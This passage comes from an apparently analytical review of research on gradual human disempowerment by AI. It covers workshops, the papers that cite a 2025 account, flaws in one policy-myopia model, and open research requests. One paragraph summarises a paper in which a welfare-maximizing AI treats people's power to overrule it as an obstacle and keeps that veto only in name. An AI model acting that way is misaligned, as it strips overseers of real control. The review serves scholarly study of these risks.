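The speaker lists for the three workshops barely overlap, with 31 people filling 32 slots. Vancouver had thirteen talks, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* announced nine speakers for San Diego, and *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced ten for Berkeley. Only Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which prepares for economic disruption from AI, appears on more than one list. In Vancouver she sorted possible futures by whether AI replaces workers or assists them, and by how widely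 people can get access to it. In San Diego she worked out what a universal basic income would involve, and one participant was struck by how expensive a global one would be. Inviting mostly new speakers each time is a good way to bring in economists, lawyers and historians, but a poor way to find out what became of last year's ideas.

There was one real exchange in Vancouver. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition can push states to treat their own citizens worse. Schaeffer, who was in the audience, could not tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. In the next talk, Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organization, answered MacInnes using evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how successful strategies spread. He argued that if only two states compete, there is a stable outcome in which citizens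 keep their welfare.

Adding a third state to the model, then a tenth, would show whether Patell's good outcome depends on having only two competitors. The answer would be useful to both Patell and Duvenaud. Duvenaud wished afterward that the organizers had pressed every speaker for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones.

### Twelve papers that cite the 2025 account

A small sample gives some idea of how researchers use the 2025 paper when they cite it. Fourteen searches of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026, for "gradual disempowerment", the paper's two titles and related wording, found twelve papers that visibly cite it. The table counts each of the twelve once, by how it uses the 2025 paper in the passages that refer to it.

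| Use of the 2025 account | Papers |
|---|---|
| Mention it only | 5 |
| Extend or criticize the concept | 3 |
| Build a model | 3 |
| Collect data | 1 |
| Reuse an earlier measure of disempowerment | 0 |

The sample leans toward computer science because much of arXiv is computer science. It leaves out RAND's report and anything published only in a journal or book. It probably also undercounts passing mentions, since a search is more likely to miss a paper that names the idea once in its references.

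Some of the mentions are slight. The 2025 paper is reference 185 in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) and appears in a footnote to *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), an essay about people handing their decisions to AI. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* lists the conference version in its references but designs its own objective. The Singapore agenda gives the idea a couple of sentences.

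The fifth case, the proposal for a token tax, shows what can go wrong when a paper adopts a concern without using the research behind it. Irwin and colleagues cite gradual disempowerment as a reason for the tax and compare the future to oil states, writing that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens even though they barely need their taxes. These two countries are therefore evidence against the gradual disempowerment argument that the paper cites.

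The three extensions develop the theory in different ways. Jedlička groups it with other accounts that assume uninterrupted progress in AI, including some about a technological singularity, and wants it to include resistance. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* asks instead how people could keep control of what they care about even if they do not control the AI systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* applies the idea to armies and calls for a formal framework that defines it. That paper came out in June 2026, the same month that another team offered a framework in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*.

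*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the most interesting theoretical addition among the models. It describes a single AI system that has no hidden goal or competitors and tries to maximize human welfare. To this system, a person's power to overrule it is an obstacle. Its best strategy can then be to leave people with the formal right to overrule it while that right loses its effect. The disempowerment that the 2025 paper warned about can therefore occur without competition.

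Douglas had asked for just this kind of argument. Oddly, *The Veto Variable* attributes the 2025 result to competitive selection among many systems, the reading he wanted corrected, and presents the single-system route as its own contribution. The route is still a contribution, because the derivation is new. But unless researchers agree on what the original theory claims, they can't tell how much a later paper has added to it.

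The other two models are the advice-channel paper and Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. Both cite the study of Claude conversations, but neither uses its measures. The advice-channel model reasonably omits them because its index depends on what a person could have achieved alone, which a chat log doesn't show. The study's measures could still help test the model's prediction that an AI trained for approval will build more reliance when it remembers its users for longer. A company could compare the rate of severe reliance among users who have the memory feature on with the rate among similar users who have it off.

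*Who's in Charge?*, the Claude study, is the only one of the twelve papers with new data on people. Two of its four authors also wrote the 2025 paper, so no independent team in the sample has collected such data.

The zero in the table is consistent with either very little reuse of measures in the field or none. Ten of the twelve papers appeared after the Claude study and so could have used its measures. If a quarter of all such papers reused a measure, a random sample of ten would still include none that did about 6 percent of the time, and this sample isn't random.

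Outside the sample, the closest thing to reuse is Komissarov's course on resisting AI's influence. He matched his teaching goals to the categories of the Claude study and graded each match as strong, plausible or weak, but warned that he had done this after the fact and might be rationalizing. He found the best matches for distorted beliefs, values and actions, and fewer for emotional attachment. He borrowed the study's vocabulary but did not use it to rate his students' conversations.

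The word "disempowerment" keeps acquiring new meanings. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses it for a bystander's loss of power in a simulated grid world when an AI assistant helps someone else. The bystander lost power in 27 to 96 percent of the generated worlds, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. The rate was highest with an assistant that inferred its user's goal and pursued it, and lowest with one that tried to widen its user's options.

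Suppose a woman lets an AI manage her pension. It does well, she agrees with its choices, and over the years she forgets how to manage it herself. By the definition in the Claude study she is not disempowered, because her beliefs are true and her actions fit her values. The advice-channel index adds the control she has given up and subtracts what she has gained, so it could show a net loss or a net gain. RAND's method would test whether she can still make decisions about her pension without the AI's agreement. The grid-world measure would apply to her neighbors, not to her. It is reasonable to have four measures of four things, but until somebody applies two of them to the same people, no one will know whether they rise and fall together.

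### "Policy myopia" up close

Sahoo's March 2026 paper, which he wrote as a fellow of the Cambridge mentorship program MARS, deserves a closer look because it is explicitly a contribution to gradual disempowerment theory. Its equation guarantees the collapse the paper predicts, and its budget figures contradict each other. It also has problems with its sources that directly affect whether anyone could build on the work.

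Sahoo sets the rate at which unused human capacity decays at 9 percent a year. To support the claim that complex skills decline by 10 to 20 percent a month, he cites an article whose title, "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", suggests the opposite. For the second rate, 8 percent for capacity lost through delegation, he cites a 1989 book as having tracked the privatization of British prisons, but the first privately run prison in Britain opened in 1992. He also cites an essay on superintelligence and corporate capitalism for how much capability organizations lose when a key person leaves. A later modeler who took both rates from this paper would be reusing an earlier result, as a research program should, but would be no closer to measuring either one.

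The paper also introduces seven concepts that it describes as novel. At least two are close to ideas already in the 2025 account, and renaming them makes the literature look bigger and harder to search. The "cross-domain disempowerment cascade" is mutual reinforcement, and the "reversibility threshold" is the tipping point that Kulveit and colleagues asked researchers to locate.

Some of Sahoo's ideas are still usable. He proposes tracking how often people challenge an AI's recommendations, how long experts stay in jobs concerned with prevention, and whether agencies can still coordinate without AI. He gives no data for these measures, but a government could collect it. Researchers could also test his idea of "legitimacy laundering". He suspects that a formal complaints channel can make people accept more automation even if hardly any complaints succeed. A study could tell one group of citizens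 that an automated benefits system has an appeals process, tell a second group the same thing but add that 1 percent of appeals succeed, and ask both how many more decisions they would let the system make.

He acknowledges that his parameters are uncertain and that one country's budget is limited evidence. A short workshop paper with a single author would also be an unfair standard for judging every paper under this label. Still, the paper cites the Claude study but uses none of its measurements. It bases the rate of loss through delegation partly on two older papers about people working with AI.

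### What became of Douglas's requests

Douglas, who co-wrote the founding paper, offered to review ten project outlines for free. Seven had arrived by the last recorded edit of his post, and a later copy of the list still gives seven. The offer was not fully taken up, but seven people did write a plan, and others may have started work without asking him. There is no public record of what the seven went on to do.

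The table compares his main requests with the closest work since. Most of it would probably have happened without his list.

| Request | Closest work since | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of human influence | The Claude study, RAND's coalition counts, several proposed indexes | The busiest area, but each measure still has only its inventors as users |
| Best versions of the counterarguments | Essays by Davidson and GideonF, the one-agent-per-person experiment | Good pieces, no synthesis |
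| Causes other than competition | *The Veto Variable* | One formal argument |
| Tests of how well AI works with people | The benchmark by Sturgeon and colleagues | Partial, since it uses artificial messages and no live users |
| Simulated societies | The one-agent-per-person experiment | Small groups of AI agents, no human players |
| Historical parallels | MacInnes and Dafoe on competing states | A talk, and apparently nothing on the four cases Douglas named |
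| Futures that are both good and feasible | Workshop talks | No agreed candidate |
| When property, currency and legal rights fail | Apparently nothing substantial | Open |
| A formal theory of hierarchical agency | Kulveit's continuing research on cooperation across scales | Open |

Researchers have taken up the requests that suit tools they already had, by labeling conversations and writing a benchmark. Nobody has taken up the requests for history and the study of institutions, although that work needs no computing budget. This is probably because the people who read his post mostly work in AI, and the people who could write about Meiji Japan never saw it.

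A reader made a related point in a comment on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a forum post about how people avoid the subject. Each specialist assumes that the solution lies in a field they understand less well than their own, and if everyone does this, nobody works on the problem. For instance, an economist might expect voters to share out the wealth from AI, while a political scientist might expect wealthy citizens to keep their governments in check.

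### Whether it is too early to tell

The field has produced a few definitions, some models and one large dataset in under two years, which is quick compared with research on oil states. Hossein Mahdavy described the rentier state in 1970, Ross's statistical test appeared 31 years later, and political scientists are still arguing about the result.

Even the better-known AI dangers are in a similar position. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the assessment of loss-of-control risk in general as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers who study sudden takeover can at least test today's models for particular dangerous abilities. Researchers who studied oil states could wait because those states and their records would still be available later, but records of how offices worked before AI will be much harder to reconstruct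 in 2030.

Attendees of the San Diego workshop disagreed about how much progress it showed. One thought the participants had no good answers but were beginning to converge on useful perspectives and approaches. Another replied that there had been fairly little specific, technical discussion of economics or politics after AGI, mainly because it is nobody's job to think about these questions. Both can be right, since researchers usually agree on where to look before they have results, and can go years after agreeing without getting any.

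Some useful work is clearly accumulating under other names, and more may be, which is the best answer to the complaint. To measure who was in control in Claude conversations, Shao and colleagues reused the Human Agency Scale, which an earlier Stanford project had developed to record how much human involvement different jobs need. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) draws on a formal model of delegation and skill by Huang and Vishnoi from the same year.

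It also distinguishes what people can do, how much they depend on AI, and how much work they hand over, which cruder models treat as one thing. It divides ability into several kinds, because someone who delegates may get worse at doing a task and better at supervising it. The model by Park and colleagues has a single number for skill, so it can't represent that person. Park's team did, however, take a rough forgetting rate from a study of doctors. Robbins answered the economists' model of knowledge collapse by disputing one of its assumptions.

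This ordinary scientific back-and-forth is happening in research on deskilling, human-AI collaboration and the economics of knowledge, most of which concerns individuals and their skills. Much less of it covers whether governments still answer to citizens, or whether a loss in the economy spreads to the state, the subjects of the 2025 paper's boldest claims. So the complaint is too harsh about the research on individuals but, so far, roughly right about the research on governments and the economy.

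A small project could combine two of these efforts. Anthropic has already let outside groups query its usage data, so a team could apply the Human Agency Scale and the situational disempowerment ratings to the same sample of conversations. If the AI took the lead in most of the conversations with distorted judgment, researchers could use the cheaper measure alone. If people were firmly in charge in many of them, as they seem to be when they ask about their health, researchers would need both measures.
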